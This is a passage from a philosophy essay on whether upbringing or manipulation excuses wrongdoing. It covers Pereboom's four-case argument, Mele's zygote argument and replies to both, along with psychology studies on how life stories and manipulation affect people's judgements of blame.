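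Widom and Maxfield updated the records in 1994. The table shows their results from the National Institute of Justice's *An Update on the "Cycle of Violence"* (2001).

| Arrested by 1994 | Abused or neglected | Comparison group | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a juvenile | 27.4% | 17.2% | 59% |
| As an adult | 41.6% | 32.5% | 28% |
| For a violent crime | 18.1% | 13.9% | 30% |

The maltreated children were also younger at their first arrest and committed nearly twice as many offences, according to a summary on VAWnet, an American online resource on violence against women. *Childhood Maltreatment and Violent Outcomes* (2020), a more recent review by Fitton, Yu and Fazel, combined 18 studies that followed children over time and found that maltreatment raised the odds of later violence by a factor of about 1.8.

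So there is good evidence that maltreated children are more likely to offend, but it is less clear how much of the increase is caused by the maltreatment. Families that mistreat their children may differ from other families in other ways, including inherited traits, and matching removes only some of these differences. Arrests also depend on the police. In Widom's sample, maltreatment was associated with more arrests for violence among black children but not among white children, which might partly reflect where the children lived and how the police treated them.

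More than four-fifths of the maltreated children had no arrest for a violent crime, but that does not show that Harris could have refrained too. People who survive the same car crash do not all have the same injuries, so the fact that most of them can walk does not show that a particular survivor can. Harris's brother, thirteen months older, grew up in the same house and went on to lead an ordinary life, but the two boys did not have the same childhood. "Perhaps I was just luckier," the brother told the Seattle Times, saying that Robert was "slower" than the other children and so got hit more.

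The higher arrest rate does not show that Harris was unable to refrain, either. The same difference in arrests could arise if maltreatment destroyed the self-control of a few children and left the rest unharmed, or if it made many children slightly angrier but left them all able to hold back. To know whether Harris could have refrained, we would need evidence about him, such as whether he ever held back from hurting someone when he had nothing to fear.

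### What would excuse the swindlers' daughter?

The swindlers' daughter had a much gentler childhood than Harris, more like JoJo's. On each view, a different feature of her upbringing would excuse her lie to the bus driver.

| View | An upbringing excuses if | Is the daughter excused? |
|---|---|---|
| Deep self | it makes her do things that do not express her own values | Only if she lies against her values |
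| Normative competence | it leaves her unable to see or act on the reasons against lying | Only if she cannot see or act on the driver's claim to the truth |
| Quality of will | because of it, her act shows no disregard for the victim | No, because she knows what he could lose and cares very little |
| Rosen and Zimmerman | it leaves her unaware that lying is wrong, through no fault of her own | Only if she believes the lie is permissible, and no knowing wrong led to that belief |
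| Fair opportunity | it leaves her without a fair chance to avoid lying | Partly, if honesty was much harder for her to learn than for most people |

The deep self and normative competence views differ most if her parents succeeded completely. She then has no excuse on the deep self view, because she lies wholeheartedly, but the best possible excuse on the normative competence view, because her parents have left her unable to see anything wrong with lying. The normative competence view seems closer to the truth about whether sanctions are fair, because it would be strange if parents could make their daughter deserve more punishment just by corrupting her more thoroughly.

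Her parents probably did not succeed completely, however. Her sales talk works only because customers expect honesty, so she must know that other people disapprove of lying. Knowing this is not quite the same as seeing for herself that lying is wrong. But she broke off her sales talk for the customer who sounded like her grandmother, which suggests that her parents narrowed the range of people she cares about without destroying her ability to care. Her upbringing may therefore reduce her blame, but it does not remove it.

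How long ago she left home also matters. If she lied to the bus driver at eighteen, during her first week away from her parents, she had barely had a chance to learn that she shouldn't cheat strangers. If she was forty, she had probably spent years hearing from customers who had lost their savings, and she could have either taken in what they told her or stopped answering the phone.

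## Is an agent responsible if someone designed its character?

The swindlers wanted their daughter to become a liar, but they could not be sure that she would. Philosophers have imagined cases in which a controller ensures that an agent will do a particular thing by giving it a character or changing the one it has. The agent then does it for its own reasons. Many people think the agent is not responsible. Proponents of the manipulation argument add that, if determinism is true, ordinary agents do not differ from this one in any way that matters, so they are not responsible either.

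The manipulation argument concerns where acts come from, not what people could have done instead, so it threatens even compatibilists who have given up the alternative possibilities principle. McKenna says in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* that the debate over determinism largely comes down to this argument for philosophers who no longer argue about alternatives.

### Pereboom's four cases

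The best-known version comes from Pereboom. In each of his four cases, Professor Plum kills Ms White out of self-interest.

1. In the button case, neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain from a distance. Just before he starts to reason about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, knowing that he will then decide to kill her. He would not have killed her otherwise.
2. In the program case, neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time. They do nothing more, but the program ensures that he decides to kill White in the situation he later faces.
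3. In the training case, Plum's household and community strictly trained him to reason in the same way, when he was too young to resist.
4. In the ordinary case, Plum grew up normally in a world where determinism is true, and he became just as selfish.

Pereboom stipulates that Plum always meets the conditions for responsibility that leading compatibilists have proposed. No irresistible desire drives him, and he approves of the desire he acts on. He responds to reasons, including moral ones when his selfish reasons are weaker.

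Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in the button case. He then argues that no difference between neighbouring cases could make Plum responsible in one but not the other. Many years separate the programming from Plum's decision, but the delay seems irrelevant. The training produces the same character by more familiar means. Pereboom concludes that Plum is not responsible in the ordinary case either, and he thinks the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision in every case.

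The training case describes an upbringing like that of the swindlers' daughter. Anyone who excuses the programmed Plum but blames the daughter has to say what the programmers did that her parents did not. Her parents' training alone did not guarantee that she would lie to the bus driver, since she once stopped partway through the same sales talk. But if determinism is true, her training together with everything else that affected her did guarantee it.

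Pereboom has changed the button case. In his 2001 version, the neuroscientists created Plum and produced his every state from moment to moment. Demetriou (2010), in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, objected that this leaves it unclear who controls Plum's behaviour. If the scientists produce all his states, he fails to meet the compatibilist requirement that he regulate his own conduct, but if he does regulate it, their interference seems too slight to excuse him.

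In 2014, Pereboom reduced the interference to a brief boost to Plum's selfishness. He pointed out that people are still agents under such influences, as when someone behaves less charitably because the home team has lost. This makes it easier to believe that Plum still decides for himself, but less obvious that he is blameless, because we would not excuse a murderer who would have spared his victim if his team had won.

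### Diana and Ernie

Alfred Mele's zygote argument (2006) does without any interference in the agent's brain. Diana, a goddess who lives in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. From the laws of nature and the state of the universe, she works out that a zygote with a particular make-up, placed in a woman called Mary, will grow into a man who will bring the event about. She puts the zygote together atom by atom. Thirty years later Ernie, a sane and self-controlled adult, thinks the matter over, judges that the act is best and does it. Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, quotes Mele's premises, which run roughly as follows:

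1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote in a deterministic universe, Ernie is not free and is not responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, the origin of Ernie's zygote does not differ significantly from that of any normal human zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and responsibility.

Mele supports the second premise by imagining another deterministic universe in which an identical zygote forms in Mary naturally, at the same time. The Ernie in that universe lives exactly the same life. Neither Ernie has any say over the zygote, the rest of his universe or the laws of nature, so it is hard to see how only one of them could be responsible. Mele is undecided about the first premise, and therefore about the conclusion.

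### Values replaced overnight

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele describes a philosopher, Beth, whose values are changed when she is an adult. Her colleague Ann works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is equally talented but cares more about other things, for reasons she has thought through over many years. Their dean wants Beth to produce as much as Ann, so he secretly hires psychologists to find out which values make Ann work so hard, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. Beth now works as Ann does and is just as content. Mele thinks that Ann governs her own life in this respect but Beth does not.

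Nobody deserves blame for working hard, so a later pair of Mele's cases is more useful here. De Marco and Cyr quote both in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. When Chuck was younger, he enjoyed torturing animals but had some misgivings, so he freely set out to get rid of them, as the self-taught liar did with his scruples. Today he kills a homeless man. Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth when she went to bed last night. While she slept, a team replaced her values with Chuck's but left her memory alone. She wakes up surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour, sees no good reason not to, and kills him that afternoon. Most people would probably blame Chuck and not Sally, although they have similar values when they kill.

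Designing an agent from the start differs from overwriting one later because it displaces no earlier self. Beth had values of her own and could have judged the new ones if anyone had offered her reasons for them. The brainwashers bypassed that ability and took away much of what she cared about. Diana did neither to Ernie, because a zygote has no values or judgement. This difference does not show that Ernie is responsible, but it does mean that a theory can excuse Beth and Sally without excusing him.

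Some philosophers have wondered whether the woman who wakes up in Sally's bed is still Sally. If she is a new person, then like Ernie she has no earlier self, and the two cases are more alike than they first appeared. But her memories and her surprise suggest that she is the same woman and has been changed.

Philosophers who think responsibility depends on how an agent got its character hold a historical view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares responsibility on this view to sunburn. Two burns may look exactly alike, but only one caused by the sun is a sunburn. On a structural view, responsibility is more like weight, because it depends only on what the agent is like at the time, not on how the agent came to be that way.

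### Accepting that the designed agent is responsible

In McKenna's terms, philosophers who accept that the manipulated agent is responsible give a "hard-line" reply, and those who look for a difference between that agent and an ordinary one give a "soft-line" reply. Frankfurt takes the hard line about nearly every case, because his view is structural. He says that if a manipulator gives someone a whole new character, that person is morally responsible for the choices it leads to. He argues that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and that it is irrelevant whether those circumstances are natural forces or other people's designs.

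Frankfurt's view is hard to accept about Sally. On her first afternoon with Chuck's values, she hardly seems to deserve the blame he does. If she killed again twenty years later, after plenty of time to see what she had become, we would be much more inclined to blame her. Frankfurt's view does not explain why the twenty years should matter. McKenna suggested in 2004 that people like Sally are fully responsible for what they do but are responsible for fewer things. On his account, both are to blame for the killing, but Chuck is also to blame for making himself a man who would enjoy it. That explains some of the difference, but many people will doubt that Sally deserves full blame even for the killing.

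Wolf and Nelkin's view may excuse Sally if her new values have destroyed her ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. But suppose the team instead gives Chuck the old Sally's values, and he spends the next day helping strangers. He acts well for good reasons, so Nelkin thinks he deserves praise. Mele's readers may feel that he deserves no more credit than Sally deserves blame, since the team made him kind.

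The hard line is more convincing about Plum and Ernie. McKenna grants that Pereboom's four cases are alike in every way that matters, but goes through them in reverse, starting with the ordinary case. There, Plum can feel remorse, resent an insult and take pride in what he does, like any other adult. Someone who has not made up her mind about determinism has no decisive reason to say that he isn't responsible. If the cases are alike, she should be equally undecided about the button case. McKenna claims only that it is not clear that Plum lacks responsibility in the button case.

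Pereboom answers that an undecided person should look for considerations that could settle the question, and that the button case provides one. He thinks it draws attention to the kind of cause that people normally overlook when they consider themselves free. This is a fair answer if we are reacting to Plum's lack of control over the causes of his decision. If we are reacting to something else, such as the scientists' intrusion into his brain, our reaction should not guide our judgement of the ordinary case.

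Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, takes a similar approach to Ernie. John and Mary use contraception, it fails, and they have a son, Ernie, who performs a certain act thirty years later in a deterministic universe. Fischer argues that whether his parents wanted a child has no bearing on whether Ernie is responsible for the act. It wouldn't matter even if they had hoped for a son who would do exactly that and believed they were making sure of it. Fischer concludes that replacing the parents with Diana makes no difference either. He admits that someone could start with Diana and reason in the other direction, and calls the result a "dialectical stalemate".

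Diana knows what Ernie will do, whereas John and Mary only have hopes for their child, so a critic will resist the last step. But knowing what someone will do doesn't give you control over him. If Diana had found a naturally occurring zygote and worked out what the child would do, nobody would excuse him for that reason. In Mele's story she also chose which zygote there would be, which makes her partly to blame for what Ernie does but doesn't change his abilities or his reasons. So Fischer seems right that Ernie is as responsible as anyone else in his universe, though this leaves open whether anyone there is responsible at all.

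Some of our reluctance to blame Ernie may come from thinking about who is doing the blaming. Patrick Todd imagines a God who creates a deterministic world knowing that Ernie will commit a murder in it, and then blames him for it, which seems outrageous. Todd thinks the best explanation is that Ernie is not blameworthy. But as Matt King has pointed out, *God's* blame seems particularly wrong, and Todd's explanation doesn't account for this because it would apply to anyone's blame. If the swindlers complained that their daughter had lied to them, they would be open to the same objection as Todd's God. The bus driver can still complain, because he had no part in making her a liar.

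### Did someone get round the agent's judgement?

McKenna advises compatibilists against soft-line replies because he thinks they only delay the problem. An incompatibilist can usually describe a new case that lacks whatever difference the compatibilist finds. Several philosophers have nevertheless looked for a difference that can't be removed this way.

Mele thinks Beth's history matters because the brainwashers bypassed her capacities for control over her own mental life, leaving her with values she cannot simply shed. An ordinary adult who comes to work harder has usually had some chance to consider whether the work is worth it. Mele's account explains our judgements about Beth and Sally well. On this account, Plum also has an excuse in the button case, at least if the boost to his selfishness bypassed his ability to weigh his reasons. But the account does not distinguish Ernie from anyone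 else in his universe, because Diana finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass. Mele himself sees no way to reject the second premise of the zygote argument.

Some changes in ordinary life resemble Beth's. Some new parents and religious converts report that their values changed radically, although they neither foresaw nor controlled the change. We still hold a new father responsible if he neglects his job because he no longer cares about it. A defender of Mele can say that the father was awake throughout, spent weeks with the baby and could have thought about what was happening to him. That is probably true of most of the change, but lack of sleep may also have altered him in ways he could not assess. Bypassing therefore seems to come in degrees, with Beth and Sally as extreme cases.

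Fischer and Ravizza's theory is also historical, because it requires the agent to have made the process behind an act her own. People do this by taking responsibility for the process, usually as they grow up. A child discovers that her choices have effects. Her parents scold and thank her as if she were already a fair target of blame and praise, and in time she comes to see herself as one. Fischer and Ravizza add that this view of herself must be based on her evidence in an appropriate way, which is meant to rule out a view implanted by a manipulator.

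Ernie learns to take responsibility as other children do, so he can be responsible. Beth took responsibility for acting on her ordinary deliberation, but not for acting on whatever brainwashers might install. If she observes her new habits for a few months and accepts people's thanks and complaints about them, she may become responsible for them too, which seems plausible.

The theory has a less plausible consequence for people who refuse to see themselves as fair targets of blame. If the self-taught liar read Galen Strawson and became convinced that nobody deserves blame, he would seem to stop being responsible for his lies. It is also unclear what the theory implies about Plum. Demetriou reports that Fischer judges Plum morally responsible but not blameworthy, as Fischer and Ravizza judged Fred, who was too afraid to leave his house.

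### Does it matter that someone intended the act?

Other soft-line replies concern the controller. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias argued in 2017 that the source of an act is the factor whose connection to it would survive the widest range of changes in other circumstances. If Ernie had been going to be schooled differently, Diana would have made a different zygote, and the event she wanted would still have happened. Her intention is therefore more robustly connected to the act than Ernie's reasons are. In an ordinary deterministic world, nothing before the agent is so robustly connected to what he does, so he can be the source of his acts.

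This captures something true about control. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room because it would adjust the heating if the weather changed. But suppose Diana is lazy. She has worked out that one particular zygote will grow into someone who does what she wants, and if it wouldn't, she would have given up rather than try another. Her intention is then no longer robustly connected to Ernie's act. On Deery and Nahmias's account, Ernie now seems to be the source of the act, though nothing about his life, his reasons or his abilities is different. It is hard to believe that he deserves blame only if Diana would not have tried again.

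Deery and Nahmias have also argued that nobody could predict Ernie's conduct perfectly, even in a deterministic universe. But the zygote argument may not need perfect prediction, because people who think Ernie is not responsible would probably still think so if Diana had run a tiny risk of failure.

In *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, Schlosser attributes the difference to how well Ernie fits his surroundings. Diana does not adjust those surroundings as he grows up, so she has to build a zygote that will respond to thirty years of them exactly as she wants. Schlosser compares Ernie with Eduard, who grew up without any interference. If Diana arranges a situation in which Eduard will break a promise, Eduard still seems responsible, because the situation only brings out the character he already has. But if she arranged every situation that formed and later transformed his character, Schlosser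 thinks Eduard would not be responsible, and that the same is true of Ernie, because Diana has rigged the zygote and its surroundings to suit each other.

Schlosser is right that this never happens to ordinary people. But Mele's natural zygote suits its surroundings in the same way, and the man it becomes has exactly the same formative experiences. The only difference is that Diana didn't plan them. Schlosser's reply therefore depends on the claim that a plan can remove responsibility even when it makes no difference to what happens in the agent's life.

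Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, gives a newer reply that applies only to the button case. He argues that Plum does not intentionally decide to kill White. He starts from cases in which a desire or intention causes a matching movement in the wrong way. In Donald Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the man on the other end of his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. His desire made him drop the man, but he did not drop him intentionally. In Christopher Peacocke's example, a neurophysiologist reads someone's intentions and produces the nerve impulses needed to carry them out, so the neurophysiologist controls the person's movements even though they match the person's intentions.

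Buckareff thinks the button case has the same structure. Plum intends to make up his mind, and the neuroscientists then steer his reasoning to the result they intend. In the ordinary case, Plum guides his own reasoning, so he can decide intentionally even if determinism is true. Buckareff allows that Plum would still be an agent if a brain implant helped him make decisions, because the implant has no goal of its own. He also distinguishes the scientists' button from the news that the home team has lost, since nobody uses the news to ensure a particular decision.

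Buckareff's reply works well against the 2001 version, in which the scientists produce Plum's every state. It is less convincing against the later version, in which they press a button and Plum then does the reasoning. Suppose a stray radio signal, not sent for this purpose, changes Plum's brain in exactly the same way. Buckareff traces the loss of agency to the scientists' intentions, so he would presumably have to say that Plum makes a decision after the stray signal but not when the scientists press the button. Yet in both cases Plum has the same thoughts in the same order, and they lead to the same murder.

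### Taking the controller away

Pereboom uses a similar case to argue that the manipulators' intentions don't matter. He says Plum would still not be responsible if the cause were a machine that had come into existence spontaneously, with no designer. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who was as kind as Sally until an electromagnetic storm changed her values overnight. Natalie also kills her neighbour, and she seems as blameless as Sally, although nobody planned the change in her values.

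Fischer draws the opposite conclusion from an example in which a fertility clinic has too few zygotes, so a random number determines whether a robot will implant one in Mary. The robot has no goals or conscious states. Fischer thinks it obvious that the robot's involvement doesn't affect whether Ernie is responsible thirty years later. He cannot see how it would make a difference if Diana sneaked into the clinic and implanted the same zygote herself.

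These examples support each other even though the storm changes someone who already had a character and the robot helps to start a life. In both, our judgement stays roughly the same when we take away the controller's intentions. This suggests that Sally has an excuse because something overrode her values, not because someone intended it to. It also suggests that Ernie doesn't have that excuse. If Pereboom's machine set Plum's dispositions at the beginning of his life, it would do for him roughly what genes do for everyone, and only someone who already accepted incompatibilism would have much reason to excuse him.

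Kearns poses a dilemma about whether Diana's manipulation helps to make Ernie unfree. If it does, Ernie differs from ordinary agents, whom nobody has manipulated, and we cannot draw conclusions about them from his case. If it does not, we should still find it intuitive that Ernie is unfree when the manipulation is absent or fails. Kearns describes deterministic worlds in which it fails. In one, Diana miscalculates and Ernie's life is nothing like the one she planned. In another, he discovers her plan, rebels and lives quite differently. Few people who are not already incompatibilists would say that this rebel is unfree, though his actions are just as determined as those of the original Ernie.

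Todd replies that Diana may help us see that Ernie is unfree without helping to make him unfree. Similarly, a dye can reveal bacteria without putting them there. But biologists trust a dye because they can check in other ways that the bacteria are present. Schlosser objects that we have no independent reason to think determinism makes Ernie unfree, so we should distrust an intuition that we have only when Diana is in the story. Compatibilists can therefore accept Kearns's dilemma without deciding whether Ernie is responsible.

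Mele has also tested Pereboom's claim that determinism best explains why Plum is not responsible. In his version of the case, Plum has a small chance of passing out instead of deciding to kill White. Plum's decision is no longer determined, but he still seems not to be responsible. De Marco and Cyr describe a woman with newly implanted values who could still have chosen a different victim. Such cases are a problem for incompatibilists who believe that people are sometimes free, because the manipulated person may also meet their conditions for freedom. Pereboom does not face this problem, since he thinks nobody deserves blame in the basic sense.

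Demetriou, who now publishes as Kristin Mickelson, argued in 2015 that the zygote argument is invalid. Its conclusion is that determinism *rules out* responsibility, but its premises support only the claim that nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible, which could be true for some other reason. No fish in a certain lake can read, but the lake does not prevent them from reading. Likewise, if Galen Strawson is right that responsibility requires an impossible kind of self-creation, nobody in any universe is responsible, and determinism is not the reason. De Marco and Cyr agree that the argument needs a further premise to show that determinism rules out responsibility. This is a good objection to the argument as Mele states it, but it does little to help compatibilists, because the weaker conclusion also contradicts their view.

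### Education and indoctrination

If Plum's training excuses him, other people's upbringings may excuse them too. Every parent gives a child values before the child can agree to them. Robert Kane uses B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* to show what might be wrong with instilling values this way. Skinner's community conditions its children to want only what they will be able to have. As adults they can do whatever they want, nobody coerces or punishes them, and the founder calls the community the freest place on earth. Kane thinks these adults' wills are not their own, because their conditioners created their purposes. But parents also create many of their children's first purposes, so this alone cannot distinguish Walden Two from an ordinary family.

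The method that worked for Beth does not help either. Beth already had values, so we could say that the brainwashers bypassed them. A two-year-old has too few values for her parents to consult, and too little ability to assess new ones. Waiting until she was old enough to choose would not be kinder. A child who learned nothing about other people's feelings would not grow up with freely chosen values, and she might never be able to see why anyone's feelings mattered.

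Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers argue that responsibility requires the values behind an act to be authentic, in addition to the usual conditions of control and knowledge. An adult's new values may be inauthentic if someone instilled them by bypassing her judgement. A young child's values cannot be authentic in themselves, but they can be authentic in relation to the responsible adult she may become. Haji and Cuypers therefore consider early teaching acceptable if it leaves the child able to meet the conditions for responsibility later, and indoctrination if it prevents her from doing so.

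Suppose two families of swindlers teach their daughters that strangers exist to be cheated. One family lets its daughter ask why a customer is crying and hear the customer's answer. The other slaps its daughter whenever she asks, and keeps her away from anyone who might tell her. Under Haji and Cuypers's test, the second daughter has a much better excuse, because her family tried to make sure she could never question the values it taught her.

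Good values can come from indoctrination too. A boy whose parents beat him for every fib may grow up so terrified of lying that he tells a murderer where his friend is hiding. The rule he learned is nearly always right, but the way he learned it left him unable to see when it is wrong. By contrast, parents who tell a toddler not to bite, without giving reasons she is too young to follow, do not stop her from judging that rule for herself as an adult.

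Parents can apply the test without first solving the problem of free will, but it does not answer Pereboom. Plum in the training case grew up able to consider moral reasons and to act on them when his selfish reasons were weaker, so his training may well pass. Pereboom will say that the training, together with other things beyond Plum's control, still determined what he would do to White. We can't know whether an upbringing allows for responsibility until we know what responsibility requires, which is what the two sides disagree about.

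### What each reply says about Plum, Ernie and Beth

| Reply | Plum in the button case | Ernie | Beth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt's structural view | Responsible, if he wholeheartedly approves of the desire he acts on | Responsible on the same terms | Responsible on the same terms |
| McKenna's hard line | Not clearly lacking responsibility | Not clearly lacking responsibility | As responsible as Ann for what she does, but not for her character |
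| Bypassing (Mele) | Not responsible, if the button got round his judgement | No different from anyone else in a deterministic universe | Not responsible |
| Taking responsibility (Fischer and Ravizza) | Not responsible, if the button replaced his own way of reasoning | Responsible, because he grew up as others do | Not responsible until she makes her new way of reasoning her own |
| The controller's intention (Deery and Nahmias) | The scientists are the source of the murder | Diana is the source of the act | The dean is the source, at least of the long hours he wanted |
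| Causal deviance (Buckareff) | Not responsible, because he does not decide intentionally | Left open | Left open |

No single reply is convincing for all three cases. Bypassing best explains Beth's case, and Fischer's hard line best explains Ernie's. The two replies are compatible, because having one's values overwritten can be an excuse even if having a designer is not. Plum in the button case falls between Beth and Ernie, since the interference was real but brief, and he reasoned for himself afterwards. A compatibilist could reasonably say that he deserves some blame, but less than if nobody had interfered with his brain.

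On this account, the fact that an engineer chose the built liar's disposition to deceive does not by itself excuse it. The liar had no earlier character for the engineer to displace, so it is to blame only if the swindlers' daughter would be to blame if she had the same understanding and ability to act on reasons for honesty. It would have a much better excuse if it had been honest for years and the engineer had replaced its values the night before it spoke to the bus driver.

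## How do people and courts treat an offender's past?

Much of the argument about Plum, Sally and JoJo depends on how readers react, and most of those readers are philosophers or their students. Psychologists have put similar cases to thousands of other people. Courts have had to decide what to do with real offenders whose childhoods resembled that of Robert Harris, the California murderer.

### What a life story changes

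Gill and Cerce (2017), in *He never willed to have the will he has*, ran six experiments in which some participants read how a wrongdoer came to be the sort of person he is. One wrongdoer was James, an office bully who humiliates his staff. All participants read about his bullying, but only some read that his father had abused him and that he grew up thinking bullying was normal.

Participants then rated their anger at James, his freedom of action (whether he could choose to stop bullying) and his control of self-formation (whether he had freely become a bully). The life story lowered blame and perceived control of self-formation but did not change perceived freedom of action. According to Gill's summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), this happened for offences ranging from intellectual arrogance to multiple murder.

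Pity for James does not seem to explain the result, because how much participants thought he had suffered was unrelated to how much they blamed him. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* reports that blame also fell when James's parents had spoiled him. So the swindlers' daughter might benefit from telling the bus driver about her childhood, even though it was fairly gentle.

Participants seem to have at least partly accepted her complaint that she did not make her own character. This fits views on which responsibility depends on the source of a person's character better than views on which it depends only on whether the person could have done otherwise. But they still blamed James, whereas Galen Strawson's argument implies that nobody is truly responsible. They also became less inclined to make wrongdoers suffer but still wanted just as much to press them to improve, which is roughly what Pereboom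 recommends.

These experiments measured blame mainly by asking about anger and similar feelings. Someone can feel less angry with James without thinking he deserves less blame, so the ratings may partly reflect a change of mood.

Gill and Zungu (2023), in *What do other people think he deserves*, repeated the test with Harris's case. They divided 520 psychology students into 192 small groups. All the groups heard about the murders, and most also heard about his childhood. Each group discussed the case for ten minutes with an actor posing as another student, and then its members gave their opinions in private.

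When the actor stayed neutral, hearing about Harris's childhood lowered students' outrage by 0.48 standard deviations and lowered how much control they thought he had over the person he became by 0.42. Their view of his freedom of action barely changed. When the actor argued that Harris had had little chance of turning out differently, outrage was 0.72 standard deviations lower than in groups that heard only about the murders, and students also thought he had less freedom of action.

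In other groups, the actor argued that the students should ignore Harris's childhood. These students rated his control over his own character about as highly as students who had never heard of his childhood, but their outrage stayed low. This is a problem for Gill and Cerce's explanation. If people were less outraged only because they thought Harris had not shaped his own character, their outrage should have returned once they believed again that he had.

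People do not always give an offender's past much weight. Gill and Zungu describe an earlier study of mock juries in which jurors who discussed a murderer's abusive childhood most often argued for ignoring it. In another study, White participants who blamed Black people for racial inequalities disregarded a violent Black offender's life story, but the same story led them to blame a White offender less. A third found that life stories reduce blame less when the offender tells the story himself, because listeners expect someone who understands his past to know better. That expectation is more reasonable than the racial difference, since an offender's insight into his past is some evidence that he can see what is wrong with his conduct.

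### Praise for overcoming a bad childhood

If a bad childhood made people less responsible for everything they did, it should reduce praise as well as blame. Robbins, Alvear and Litton (2021) tested this in *Good deeds and hard knocks* with stories about Jane, who regularly helps strangers, for instance by giving up her seat on the subway. Participants praised her more if her parents had abused and neglected her than if they had been loving. The difference was 0.45 standard deviations in a study of 348 people and 0.39 in a study of 400.

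Robbins and colleagues suggest that people think kindness takes more effort after such a childhood. They contrast this with the hypothesis that people see victims as less capable of acting, which predicts less praise for Jane.

Robbins has since found both less blame for bad acts and more praise for good ones. In an account published by the Association of American Universities, he explains that people attribute the bad acts to the environment and the good ones to who the person is deep down. The effect on praise is less certain. It disappeared in one later experiment when the character was a woman, although Jane was also a woman.

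The pattern is broadly what we would expect on Wolf and Nelkin's view, since a bad childhood can damage the ability to act well, but anyone who acts well evidently has that ability. It also fits a deep self view, if people assume that everyone's deep self is good. That assumption would help the swindlers' daughter, but people's willingness to make it is not enough to show that it is true.

### When someone else planned the act

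Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality* (2015), asked whether people blame someone less if another person meant them to do wrong. In their first study, 78 Americans read about industrial workers who run short of food, raid a village and kill innocent people. In one version, the government destroyed food stores on purpose to provoke a raid, while in the other it destroyed them by accident. The workers' situation is the same in both, and the story gives no sign that they know about any plan.

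Participants blamed the workers 0.62 standard deviations less when the government had planned the raid. In a second study, with 334 people, the government always planned a raid on a particular village, but the workers sometimes raided a different one. Participants blamed the workers slightly less when they raided the village the government had intended (a difference of 0.22).

A further study of 300 people counts against one possible explanation, that people imagine a worse famine when someone causes it deliberately. Participants were more likely to say the planner made the others act, but they did not think the situation itself had any more influence.

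Deery and Nahmias held that a controller's intention can displace the agent as the source of an act, and the results suggest that they were right about how people judge manipulated agents. But it is hard to see why such an intention should excuse anyone. If a worker killed a farmer, it would be a poor defence that he happened to choose the village the government wanted. If an unknown plan affects how we judge the workers, the goddess Diana's plan may also affect how we judge Ernie, whom she designed.

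Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, ran seven experiments with 480 people each to find out which features of manipulation matter. In one of their stories, something falls from a skyscraper into a cup of coffee, and a businessman jumps up and knocks over a table, which kills a man. Across the experiments, whatever drops the object changes gradually from a pigeon to a scheming tourist.

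It made no significant difference to the businessman's responsibility whether a person or an animal had dropped the object, or whether the person had dropped it on purpose or foreseen the businessman's reaction. The next three changes did matter. The table gives the ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, when the businessman himself intends to kill Cedric.

| What the tourist does in addition | Businessman's responsibility before | After |
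|---|---|---|
| Intends to make the businessman jump up | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| Intends Cedric's death too | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Uses a drug that makes the businessman want to kill | 5.42 | 3.63 |

Only the drug brought the average rating below the midpoint of the scale. Murray and Lombrozo describe the drug as bypassing the businessman's normal reasoning. The smaller effects may have little to do with manipulation. The businessman's intentions lowered ratings of the tourist's responsibility by similar amounts, even though he could not have manipulated the tourist, who acted before him.

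Murray and Lombrozo conclude that manipulation arguments fail if they rely on ordinary intuitions. People excuse a manipulated agent only when someone has bypassed his reasoning, and determinism doesn't bypass anyone's reasoning. This supports Mele's explanation of why Beth and Sally have an excuse. But the drug makes the businessman "desperately" want to kill someone, so participants may have excused him because the desire seemed irresistible. Pereboom stipulates that Plum has no such desire. An experiment in which a drug gave someone a calm, moderate preference for killing would test his argument better.

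### Determinism in the abstract and in a murder

In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism* (2007), Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe described to students a Universe A, in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every human decision. When asked whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, 86% said no. Other students read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house, killing his wife and three children, so that he can be with his secretary. Of this group, 72% said Bill was fully morally responsible.

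Nichols and Knobe suggested that horror at the murders distorts people's judgement. In a further experiment, students were much more likely to hold a rapist in Universe A responsible than a tax cheat there. But a later meta-analysis by Adam Feltz and Florian Cova found that emotion had only a small effect across such studies, too small to explain the difference between the abstract and concrete answers.

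Another possibility is that people misunderstand determinism. Dylan Murray and Eddy Nahmias argued in 2014 that most people who think determinism removes responsibility take it to mean that our beliefs and decisions have no effect on what we do. In 2020, Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues found that many participants who held determined agents responsible also misunderstood it, because they still imagined that those agents' choices were open. So neither the 86% nor the 72% is a reliable measure of what people would think if they fully understood the case.

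The abstract result does not seem to be limited to American students. In 2010, Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues asked students in the United States, Hong Kong, India and Colombia whether anyone in the deterministic universe could be fully responsible, and most in each place said no. In 2019, Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues surveyed 5,268 people in twenty countries about a particular wrongdoer. Participants tended to hold him responsible even if he lacked alternatives or was not the ultimate source of his act. Whether he was the source mattered more to Americans, Europeans and people in the Middle East than to participants in Asia.

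### Can surveys settle the dispute?

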